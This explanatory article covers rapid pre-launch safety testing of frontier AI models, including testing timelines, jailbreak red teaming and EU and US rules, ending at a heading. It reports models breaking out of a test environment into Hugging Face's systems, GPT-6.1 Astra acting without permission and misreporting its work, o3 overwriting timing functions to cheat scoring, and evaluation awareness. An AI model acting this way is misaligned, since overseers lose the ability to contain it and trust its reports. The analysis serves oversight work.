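# Rapid safety assessments of frontier AI models before launch: speed, depth and outside scrutiny

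## What a rapid safety assessment is and why developers use one

A rapid safety assessment is a short check that an AI developer runs on a new model just before launch to judge whether releasing it could lead to severe harm. It covers only the hazards the developer considers worst, and its results help the developer decide whether to release the model. Developers run these checks on frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

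OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for handling dangerous capabilities, defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely hurt, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Most chatbot failures do far less harm, and developers deal with them separately. Severe harm could come from misuse, in which someone deliberately uses a model to cause it, for instance with a biological weapon or a large cyberattack. A model could also cause such harm without anyone asking it to.

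By December 2025, twelve companies had published policies for handling risks of this kind, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Nine of the policies cover when or how often the company will test. People in the field disagree about how short testing before launch can be and still inform the developer, though few object to the testing itself.

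### From training to launch

A developer first pre-trains a model by running a very large body of text through a neural network until the network predicts well what comes next. In post-training, the developer teaches the model to follow instructions, carry out long tasks and decline harmful requests. Much of this is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well. Throughout training, the developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints. One of them eventually becomes the candidate for launch, and staff often use it before the public does. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides this path into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model advances to the next stage.

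Developers can test a model at any point in its development. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report by the frontier developers' industry body, describes lightweight automated tests that the team can use during training to detect whether a model is improving faster than planned. More intensive testing comes near the end, once there is a candidate model for release. If early results suggest minimal risk, a developer may let trusted partners use the model while its own testers continue. The rapid assessment takes place between the completion of the candidate model and its launch.

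The Forum reasons that a test close to release still comes in time, because misuse by people with few resources only becomes a serious concern once a model is widely available. That reasoning does not hold for a model that might act on its own inside the laboratory, deceive its testers, or attract a well-equipped thief during training. OpenAI faced the first of these problems in July 2026, when models it was testing broke out of their isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. It also acknowledged that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with their capabilities.

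### The basic terms

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. It first needs a capability threshold, which is a level of ability, set in advance, at which the developer must have stronger protections. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives a "novice" meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. A novice here is someone with a basic relevant technical background. A model above the threshold may still launch if the protections are good enough. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold is for capabilities that open up a new kind of threat, and it requires protections even during development. In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which its *Safety overview* describes as the company's first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity.

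The next step is elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability. Testers who ask the public version about pathogens will mostly learn that it refuses. So developers keep test versions that rarely refuse, run them at the highest settings, and add the tools an attacker might use. The Frontier Model Forum justifies this by noting that even attackers with modest means can get around refusals, either by lightly retraining the model or by using a jailbreak, a prompt that tricks it into answering. People also keep finding better elicitation techniques after release, so OpenAI treats the result of any one round as a lower bound on what the model can do.

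Poor elicitation is a common source of false negatives, test results that show no danger where danger exists. A model might fail a virology test because it lacks knowledge of virology, but it might also fail because it refused half the questions, the prompts were clumsy, it underperformed on purpose, or it lacked a tool that will come out three months later. The tester cannot identify the reason from the score alone. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers may therefore prefer to send too many models on to further testing, since missing a capability is worse than running an unnecessary test.

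Safeguards are measures that stop or limit harmful use, such as refusals, filters, account checks and monitoring. In the biology case, a developer might rely on the model to refuse, on a monitor to catch users who get past the refusal, or on a rule that only vetted laboratories get access. Developers test these safeguards through red teaming, in which people or programs try to make a model or its safeguards fail. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes red teamers using misleading instructions, role-playing and repeated questioning. A model that refuses a direct request may comply when the same user works up to it gradually over a long conversation.

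The results go into a system card, the report a developer publishes with a model. OpenAI described the card for its GPT-5.6 models as a detailed account of its work to understand and reduce their risks before deployment. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has chapters on training data, internal use, safeguards, and capabilities in biology, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Cards differ in how much they disclose, and details of how a developer reached its results can be scant, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.

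### Three different questions

A pre-launch assessment may examine what the model can do, whether its safeguards hold, and how it behaves when nobody is trying to make it misbehave. People often use the word "safe" for all three, but they require different tests. OpenAI's experience in the second half of 2026 provides an example of each.

The first concerns raw ability. OpenAI reported in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that a few days of internal evaluations in August showed such gains in Astra's coding and hacking that the company could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical threshold. This finding did not depend on whether Astra would agree to help a criminal.

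In November, testing of GPT-6.2 showed that the new models resisted jailbreaks less well than before, and OpenAI adjusted where they refuse high-risk requests. The blogger thezvi quotes the system card's passage on this in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* and considers the problem only partly fixed. Safeguard tests have to use the product as customers will use it, with refusals and filters switched on. Capability tests are better done on a low-refusal version, so a developer short of time cannot reuse one set of results for both purposes.

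OpenAI decided in September not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's own behaviour, with no attacker involved. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model fell short on staying within its authorization and on how it told users about the work it had done. The Wall Street Journal, in a report that thezvi quotes at length in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, put it more bluntly, saying the model would push ahead without asking permission and was not always honest about what it had done.

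Behaviour is probably the hardest of the three to judge quickly. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI systems, told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure test results are informative outside the test settings. Some models can also detect when they are being tested, an ability known as evaluation awareness, and may behave better as a result. OpenAI saw more signs of this in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

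### Why developers keep the check short

OpenAI's stated reason is the pace of releases. In its 2025 framework, the company said that advances in reasoning let it improve models with less training and so deploy them more often. It therefore wanted evaluations that scale, with automated tests for every covered model and occasional slower studies to confirm that those tests still work. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and GPT-6.2 on 17 November, and abandoned GPT-6.1 Astra in between. *Deployment safety*, OpenAI's running list of its safety reports, also shows GPT-6.1 Terra and two October updates to other GPT-6 models. A six-month study of GPT-6 Astra would have finished after the model had stopped being the flagship.

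Competition is another reason developers use rapid assessments. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply cut its testing time, which the newspaper's sources attributed to a wish to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. A developer that waits may lose customers to a rival that does not, and if the rival is less careful, the wait does not make the public safer. OpenAI's framework says the company may lower its own requirements if another company releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, judges that overall risk will not meaningfully rise, and stays more protective than the other company.

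Specialists are also scarce. NPR reports an estimate that the whole field of evaluation consists of a few dozen organizations worldwide. The most realistic tests, such as trials in which novices attempt laboratory work with and without a model's help, take so many resources that the Frontier Model Forum doubts they are feasible for every model. Running a short check on every model lets experts spend their time on the ones that raise concern.

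The model also keeps changing until launch. Testers can start early on a checkpoint, but further training may alter what they measured. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some developers are exploring ways to confirm that later changes stay within acceptable bounds, but that these methods are not yet reliable. The Decoder reports that a former OpenAI employee called testing checkpoints bad practice, while the company said its checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. If the employee is right, the most important tests can begin only once the model is finished, which leaves little time before a fixed launch date.

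Delay also has drawbacks for other people. OpenAI argues that models that are good at finding security flaws should help defenders fix them before attackers exploit them. Further testing delays that help. Some opponents of a slowdown argue that restrictions on American research could let China get ahead.

What a rapid assessment should cover depends on how far the developer can undo each harm. If a problem grows gradually after release, the developer can watch for it and change or withdraw the model. The Frontier Model Forum warns that this approach helps little against severe harm that comes without warning. So a developer with only a few days has good reason to spend the first hours on harms that would be enormous and irreversible, and to leave some of the others to monitoring.

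### The case against hurrying

A developer can't work out from any of this how many days a particular model needs. Critics say the launch date determines how long testing lasts, and testers fit in what they can. "This is when we should be more cautious, not less," said one tester quoted in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*. In *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, Mills (2026) reports industry insiders saying that the race for AI supremacy may be impossible to reconcile with the push for safety. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety.

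A lawsuit is only an accusation, and anonymous testers see only part of a company's work. OpenAI responded in 2025 that automation had let it strike a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Its conduct since the summer of 2026 is more informative. It has halted training, accepted what it called "great cost and delays" to its research, and introduced requirements that it says slow the release of models. If OpenAI could do this in August, it could presumably have done some of it in March, so waiting is evidently possible even though competition puts a company that waits at a disadvantage.

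The dropped release of GPT-6.1 Astra can be used to argue for or against fast assessments. Internal tests caught the fault less than a month after the previous model came out, and the company acted on them, so a fast process can work. But thezvi sees the same episode as a sign that the release cycle has become too fast and that OpenAI can safely skip a version.

The critics' better argument, to my mind an argument about margins, needs no view about anyone's motives.

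Even a large measurement error does not matter much when a model is far below a capability threshold. The Frontier Model Forum cautions that close to the threshold, a small gain on a test could mean real progress toward danger. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that its most advanced models were not capable enough to pose severe risks in areas like biology or cybersecurity, even without safeguards. Seventeen months later, it released a model above its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A developer cannot argue that such a model lacks the ability, so it has to show that its safeguards hold against determined attackers. That requires more red teaming than before, much of it by skilled people.

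Testing also gets harder as models take on longer tasks, use tools and work alongside other models. NPR quotes Anka Reuel, a Stanford doctoral candidate who studies evaluation, as calling the situation "a mess". She says each of these changes adds new sources of variation to the results.

A developer can give early access to the people with the best claim to a model, such as cyber defenders, and keep testing before it opens the model to others. The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* reports that some cybersecurity customers got the model on 3 September, with wider access to follow. Early access weakens the argument that delaying a launch withholds benefits, though it does not help the patient or the small business that still has to wait.

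### Breadth, depth and time

Whichever side is right about the deadline, a test team faces the same arithmetic once it has one. Breadth is the number of hazards it examines, depth is the work it puts into each, and time is the number of working days before the decision. For a team of fixed size,

hazards × person-days per hazard = testers × working days.

Suppose ten testers have ten working days, or a hundred person-days. They can spend twenty person-days on each of five hazards, or ten on each of ten hazards. Spending twenty on each of ten hazards would take another two weeks. Automation lets the team run more tests in a day, but it helps much less with expert judgment and hands-on laboratory work.

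OpenAI offered SecureBio, a nonprofit that evaluates models' biology capabilities, much less time to assess Astra than is often necessary under the evaluators' own voluntary standard, NPR reports, and SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment.

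## How long testing gets before launch, and what the rules require

Shortened assessments like SecureBio's of Astra are not unusual, but the public rarely hears about them. Developers may report dozens of test results in a system card, but they seldom say how many days a test took or how many people worked on it. Most of what outsiders know about this comes from staff who talked to newspapers and from passing remarks in evaluators' reports.

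### The record since GPT-4

The best-known account is an April 2025 Financial Times report. According to Investing.com's summary, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), the report drew on eight people familiar with the matter, who said staff and outside groups got "just days" to assess OpenAI's latest models. Chivers (2025), in *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*, summed up the change as a cut from months to days.

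Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* covers the same report and mentions two earlier launches. The figures for later models come from METR, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), and *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* by Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026). A dash in the table means these sources give no testing time.

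| Model and launch | Testing by the developer | Testing by outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Up to six months (Windows Central) | The same figure; press accounts do not separate the two groups |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | "Little time" for the safety team (Windows Central) | – |
| o3, April 2025 | Days, sometimes less than a week (City AM) | Days for some groups; three weeks for METR (The Decoder) |
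| GPT-5, August 2025 | – | Access for METR from four weeks before release (METR) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | – | Under a week for Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute (Charnock and colleagues) |
| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | No length in days; over 700,000 GPU-hours of automated attacks (OpenAI) | Over a month for four private red-teaming groups, from 3 June (OpenAI) |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Included a few days of evaluations in August | Much less for SecureBio than evaluators' own standard often requires (NPR) |

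Testing time has not fallen steadily. METR had longer with GPT-5 than with o3, and OpenAI called the work on GPT-5.6 its "most extensive evaluation period yet". Charnock and colleagues, who surveyed companies' and evaluators' published reports, find that outsiders typically get days rather than weeks, though they acknowledge that some recent evaluations ran longer.

The GPT-4 case is the main evidence that longer testing finds problems that shorter testing would miss. According to Windows Central, a person familiar with the testing said that testers discovered dangerous capabilities two months in. On o3's schedule, that would have been well after launch. But GPT-4's testers may have needed two months because they had to invent their tests along the way, and a team with ready-made tests might now find the same capabilities in an afternoon. Outsiders can't tell, because Windows Central did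 not identify the capabilities.

GPT-4o's release fits the critics' complaint that the launch date determines how long testing lasts. OpenAI reportedly sent invitations to the launch party before the safety team had run its tests, and one source said, "We basically failed at the process."

In three weeks of testing o3, METR found that the model tried to cheat the scoring in roughly 1–2% of test cases, once by overwriting the clock functions that were timing its code. But that was not enough time to establish how capable the model was. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* quotes METR as saying that it did the evaluation "in a relatively short time" and with only simple scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work through many steps. METR expected that more effort to draw out the model's abilities would produce higher scores. A short test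 can show that a problem exists, since one clear example is enough, but it takes far more attempts to show that a capability is absent, which is usually what a developer wants to establish before a launch.

### OpenAI's reply and the question of versions

OpenAI disputed the significance of the shorter timetable more than the timetable itself. It pointed to automation and said it had tested its models for catastrophic risks and mitigated those risks.

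Automation addresses only part of the complaint. OpenAI had earlier committed to specialised misuse tests, in which a team builds a custom dataset, trains the model further on a subject such as virology, and has experts judge the result, to show what a determined group could get out of the model with some work. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had done such tests only on older and less capable models. The Decoder notes that the safety report for o3-mini included a result of this kind for GPT-4o, released several months earlier, but none for newer models. OpenAI replied that no standard requires the extra training, and that it follows best practice and documents what it does. The claim about standards was fair in April 2025, three months before the European Union published its Code of Practice.

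Outsiders also had no way to verify OpenAI's assurance that the checkpoints it gave testers were close to the released models. The GPT-5.6 documents are more specific about which versions testers received. METR (2026) lists the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version among those it received, while OpenAI's system card records that SecureBio tested two pre-release checkpoints and a railfree version. METR's results therefore apply to the finished model, but how well SecureBio's apply depends partly on how much the model changed after testing. Repeating the most important tests on the final version would remove that doubt.

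Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*, reports a more recent OpenAI plan to let outside groups test models before they are finished, though the company had not named a partner or set terms of access.

### Why the number of days says little by itself

The Financial Times compared the testing of GPT-4 and o3 in calendar time, but without staffing figures this doesn't show how much less work OpenAI did on o3. Two testers working for six months put in about 250 person-days, the same as fifty testers working for one week. The newspaper's sources did say that testing had become less thorough and had fewer resources, which suggests that extra staff had not made up for the shorter time. However, those sources are anonymous, and people who are unhappy with a process are more likely to talk to a newspaper about it.

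Computing time is also hard to interpret. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours to automatically search GPT-5.6 for universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat the safeguards on many different requests. That would take about 29 days on a thousand chips, or about three days on ten thousand. The figure covers one kind of attack on the safeguards and doesn't measure the time specialists spent reading what the model wrote about pathogens.

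The testing windows also differ in purpose. The four private groups that began on 3 June spent their month testing safeguards by looking for jailbreaks. The same system card includes capability or behaviour results from METR, SecureBio, Apollo Research, the UK AI Security Institute and the security company Irregular, but not how long each had for testing. METR's own report on GPT-5.6 lists the versions and documents it received, but not the number of days it had.

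Evaluators may not spend all their time testing. Charnock and colleagues write that a longer window gives evaluators time to design tests for the particular model, adapt them, find bugs and run the tests again. An evaluator with five days and a broken test environment may get two days of useful results. But longer access requires the developer to assign staff to support the evaluators, and the developer may have to move its release date.

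### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act legally requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and to assess and reduce "systemic risks". This currently applies to models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The Act is vague about how developers must do this. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, supplies the detail in its safety and security chapter, which the European Commission published in July 2025.

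Signing the Code is voluntary. Companies have an incentive to sign because regulators will presume that a company that follows the Code complies with the Act, according to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University. Meta announced that it would not sign, while OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Mistral voiced support. A company that refuses must still comply with the Act in some other way. Samwald and colleagues state that adherence to the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so signing is not a complete defence.

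The Code comes closer than any of the American rules to specifying how long testing should take. It requires that evaluation teams, both the developer's own and external ones, have enough time "to competently design and/or adapt, debug, execute, and analyse" their tests. How much time is enough depends on the risk and the method, but the Code gives the example that "at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks" and evaluation methods.

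The wording on the 20 days is weaker than a minimum, though people often cite it as one, so a developer could argue that a familiar automated test needs less time, or a regulator that a new kind of test needs more. The period applies to each evaluation rather than to the whole assessment, so four teams working on four hazards could all finish within the same month. Testing also does not have to wait until training ends, because a signatory may reuse parts of an earlier assessment that still suit the model's risks, which leaves room for starting on a checkpoint. A company could therefore give every team its 20 days and still launch soon after finishing the model, if it started early and the model did not change much.

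METR's four weeks with GPT-5 roughly match the example, and its three weeks with o3 fall short of it. Apollo Research and the UK institute had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is far below the example. That alone does not prove a breach, but a company in this position would have to explain why the shorter time was adequate.

#### What a signatory must finish before launch

Before placing a model on the European market, a signatory has to complete a full assessment. It identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one, decides whether they are acceptable, and, if they are not, adds protections and assesses the model again. Four risks are compulsory:

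- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of control over a model;
- large-scale cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour.

The assessment before launch covers more than biology and hacking. Developers may run lighter automated tests during training without meeting the Code's full standards for rigour, but these tests do not replace it.

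The Code also requires a signatory to judge the risks acceptable, after allowing a safety margin, before it proceeds. The margin has to reflect possible weaknesses in the testing, including poor elicitation, so a developer that tested in a hurry should allow a larger one. But each developer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, and a company under pressure has a reason to set them loosely.

A signatory must send the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, a report on the model by the time of launch. The full report may arrive up to 15 business days late if the office considers that the signatory is acting in good faith and the signatory promptly sends an interim version with its reasons for going ahead. The assessment itself must still come before launch.

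The most useful requirement for addressing gaps in the public record may be that the report describe the access and other resources that internal and external evaluators received. This lets the AI Office learn things about testing that no system card contains, but the public may not learn them, because signatories have to publish only a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. CSET criticises this limit for restricting outside scrutiny.

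#### Similar models and missing evaluators

Signatories must bring in qualified independent evaluators as well as doing their own tests, with two exemptions.

One is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model with respect to a given risk. The model qualifies only if the developer foresees no materially different way for the harm to happen. It must also score no higher than the reference on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and have no known feature that would materially raise the risk. These conditions suit a cheaper or smaller version of an existing model. A new flagship will usually fail the benchmark condition because it is meant to perform better than existing models.

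The choice of reference model is a weakness. A model can serve as one if it has been through the full assessment and the AI Office has its report, or if it was on the market before the Code was published. The developer must also know the older model well and have no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. Under these rules, OpenAI could in principle judge a later model against o3, whose testing lasted days. If a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

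The second exemption covers a developer that looks for qualified evaluators but cannot appoint any. The search must start early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and the developer must promptly notify the evaluators it identifies. It must then treat the lack of external evaluation as an added uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. The exemption is easy to justify because few organisations do this work. But developers could also come to rely on it routinely, since evaluators are less likely to accept work that offers little time or poor access.

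The Code has some influence beyond its signatories. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) uses the Code's terms on outside evaluation as the benchmark for comparing eight developers, including Meta and three Chinese companies.

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied to new releases since 2 August 2025. The Commission was due to gain its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, including powers to demand information, obtain access to a model or order a recall. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply. Of the launches in the table, only GPT-6 Astra came after the date set for enforcement.

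### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, is binding and deals mainly with disclosure. A large developer must publish and follow a framework describing how it handles catastrophic risks. Before or when it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a report summarising its assessment of those risks and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The Act sets no minimum testing time and does not require outside evaluation, so a developer that tested for three days could comply if it followed its framework and reported the results honestly.

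The duty to follow the framework still matters, because if a company writes into it that evaluators will get four weeks, the state's attorney general can enforce what was a voluntary promise. This may also lead company lawyers to keep numbers out of the document. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit both the California law and the EU Code. The company kept its Preparedness Framework as the basis for its own decisions, including practices that go beyond what the law requires.

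New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. That deadline starts with an incident and does not affect how long developers test a model before launch. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it did not bind developers during the 2026 launches.

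### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump. NPR reports that they pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether those systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. The steps are voluntary, and the document signalled no government regulation for now.

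Reuters reported on 3 December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that the six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so auditors may start work a month before they have the standards for judging a company's controls.

These deadlines are for building an oversight system, and none reserves time for testing a particular model. Auditing a company's practices is also a different job from testing whether a model can be made to design a pathogen. An auditor might find that a company followed its procedure exactly, even if that procedure allowed only four days for testing. Whether the Accord lengthens testing will depend on what the January standards contain and how much the auditors can see. How much they can see is also the main question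 for evaluators who work inside a company.

### The case for a fixed wait

Neither the EU nor the American rules require a fixed number of days between finishing a model and using it. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) proposes such a requirement on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers publish. A legislature would set a waiting period of ten calendar days at first, perhaps rising to 90. The developer would file a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights, with an auditor, and could use that version only for safety testing until the period had passed. The rule would cover only models substantially more capable than the last one to complete its wait, and the auditor could waive it for a named version in an emergency.

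The wait would apply to internal use, which may begin well before a public launch. annawang also considered blocking the training of the next checkpoint but decided against it, partly because a block would give developers a reason to submit fewer checkpoints for testing.

A rule like this is much easier to enforce than a duty to provide "adequate" time, because an auditor can compare a fingerprint and a date without settling whether a virology test needed 12 days or 20. But the rule guarantees only that the days pass, and a company could assign two people and wait. The Code is stronger here because it also requires adequate staff, computing power and access, though those requirements leave more room for dispute. Ten calendar days is also short, roughly a third of the 20 business days in the Code's example. annawang expects the period to need lengthening as models improve, since problems that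 involve long tasks, memory or many models working together are harder to bring out in a brief test.

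## Deciding which hazards to test first

Even 20 business days are too few to test for everything that could go wrong with a general-purpose model. It might give bad medical advice, leak personal data, flatter someone in a crisis, write malware or help a customer grow a pathogen. Developers therefore agree in advance on a short list of hazards, which their testers work through before each major launch.

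### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI calls the hazards on its short list Tracked Categories. It has three: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement, which means models speeding up the research that produces better models. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk it creates meets all five of these criteria, which draw partly on Meta's framework:

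1. Plausible: OpenAI can identify a chain of causes leading from the model to severe harm.
2. Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests whose results closely track the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: there is a believable account of who would do what with the model that ends in severe harm.
4. Net new: nobody could bring about the same outcome with the tools of 2021, at the same scale and cost and with the same kind of attacker.
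5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to undo it.

It is easy to describe how a model could help someone with a basic scientific background release a dangerous pathogen. The model could explain how to obtain, grow, prepare and release the organism, and could help when a step fails. Testers can ask about each stage and have specialists judge the answers. An outbreak could kill thousands, and OpenAI thinks a new agent of the most dangerous class could kill millions. In 2021 this person could have found papers and manuals online, but not an expert willing to work out why a culture had died. Nobody can recall a contagious pathogen after its release. A biological weapon therefore meets all five criteria, and OpenAI tests for it before every launch its framework covers. Chemical weapons belong to the same category, but OpenAI gives biology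 priority because the potential harm is greater.

OpenAI's original list included political persuasion, such as a campaign using a model to sway voters through thousands of private conversations. OpenAI removed it in 2025, saying that persuasion does not fit the criteria and that many of its problems need solutions across society. The company cited its definition of severe harm but did not go through the criteria one by one.

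Political persuasion seems to fail the severity criterion most clearly. A manipulated election could do a country great damage without killing thousands of people or costing hundreds of billions of dollars. The risk is also hard to measure, since an experiment can show how far a conversation shifts someone's opinion, but not whether violence will follow. Whether persuasion fails the other criteria is more debatable. OpenAI's idea of novelty includes scale and cost, so persuasion by chatbots could count as new even though propaganda is old. No campaign in 2021 could afford a long, tailored conversation with every voter. The harm may also be hard to undo, because a country can't easily rerun an election, even if platforms delete false posts.

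OpenAI now handles persuasion through its usage rules, the document that sets out how its models should behave, and investigations of influence operations. Its testers don't have to measure persuasion before a launch.

Fortune (2025) reported that several specialists praised the change for its clearer risk categories and new attention to threats such as models copying themselves, while others, including the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, voiced concerns. thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepted that persuasion needs a response from society but thought OpenAI should still test for it. He noted that the company's earlier framework had a Critical threshold for content that could get almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. If a model could do that, it would be odd to leave the problem to usage rules.

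### Where to draw the severity line

In 2025, OpenAI set its threshold for severe harm at thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, adds a lower threshold. It covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, from a single incident. If "thousands" means at least 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" at least $200 billion, the newer threshold is at least 40 times lower for deaths and 200 times lower for money. A chemical attack that killed 300 people would meet the 2026 threshold but not the 2025 one.

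OpenAI applies the lower threshold for legal compliance and the higher one for its own decisions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets no general figure. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and gives existential threats and the fundamental destabilisation of global systems as examples. It deals with legal definitions in separate documents.

A lower threshold still leaves out some kinds of harm. The 2026 definition requires a single incident, so it could exclude a thousand deaths spread over a year among people who had each taken bad advice from a chatbot. The 2025 definition doesn't require a single incident, but slow harms may still not qualify because it requires harm to be immediate or impossible to remedy.

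A severity threshold also can't rank hazards, because it leaves out how likely they are. On likelihood, OpenAI's five criteria require only a plausible chain of causes, with no minimum probability. A one-in-ten chance of 1,000 deaths and a one-in-10,000 chance of a million deaths both give an expected toll of 100. A developer might still test for the rarer disaster first because society could not recover from it as easily, but it should make that choice openly.

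### How developers' lists compare

The main lists agree on biology and differ on much else.

| Hazard | OpenAI, 2025 framework | OpenAI, 2026 governance framework | Anthropic, July 2026 | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked | Included | Two thresholds | Compulsory |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research only | Included, but methods still in development | No threshold | Compulsory |
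| Large cyberattacks | Tracked | Included | No separate threshold | Compulsory |
| Automated AI research | Tracked | Part of loss of control | Threshold | Not a separate risk |
| Models acting against their developers' wishes | Research only | Included, partly exploratory | Threshold | Compulsory, as loss of control |
| Harmful manipulation | Outside the framework | Included, but exploratory | No threshold | Compulsory |

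Anthropic has one threshold for models that could help people with basic training make known weapons, and another for models that could help well-funded teams develop new ones. Another covers models with enough access and autonomy to sabotage important work, most likely inside AI companies at first. Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattacks, the area in which Astra reached OpenAI's Critical level.

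Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own. It considers a model dangerous if someone could misuse it to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. Google DeepMind (2025) says its "critical capability levels" mark the threats that need the most rigorous governance. In April 2026 the company added "tracked capability levels" in some domains. Meta's framework of February 2025 covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. xAI's framework of August 2025 covered loss of control and malicious use, including biological, chemical and cyber weapons.

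Google's choice weakens the argument that persuasion can't belong on a list of hazards that could cause severe harm, because a developer can include it by focusing on high-stakes cases. European law has since led OpenAI to take up the subject again too, though the company says its work on assessing manipulation is at an early stage and that monitoring after launch may address the risk better than testing beforehand. That view is in tension with the Code, which requires companies to assess manipulation before they put a model on the market.

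### The pull of what developers can measure

The "measurable" criterion is sensible because a developer may take a low score on a poor test as proof of safety. Testers with a few days also need a test they can run in that time.

But this way of setting priorities favours hazards that researchers have already studied. Anthropic's threshold for automated research covers any field in which fast progress could threaten international security, including energy, robotics and weapons. For now, Anthropic tests only AI research, partly because that is easier to assess. Starting there also makes sense because faster AI research could bring on all the other threats sooner, but a model could become skilled at designing weapons before anyone has designed a test for it.

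Nuclear weapons raise the same problem. OpenAI classed them as a "Research Category", its label for capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but do not yet meet its criteria. One reason is that fissile material is hard to obtain, which makes the threat less likely. Another is that nobody can study the subject fully without classified information, which makes the risk harder to measure but would not make an attack less deadly.

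OpenAI's Research Categories are meant to address this bias. The company commits to working out how harm in these areas could happen and to developing tests for it, but not to running those tests at every launch or finishing the research by a given date.

"Long-range autonomy", a model's ability to carry out something like a cyberattack over many steps without human direction, mattered sooner than its place on OpenAI's list suggested. OpenAI put it among the Research Categories in April 2025. Fifteen months later, models OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it thought riskiest and had not monitored every training run and test in which models used tools. In August 2026 it wrote that it needed an approach that went beyond its current framework.

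### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

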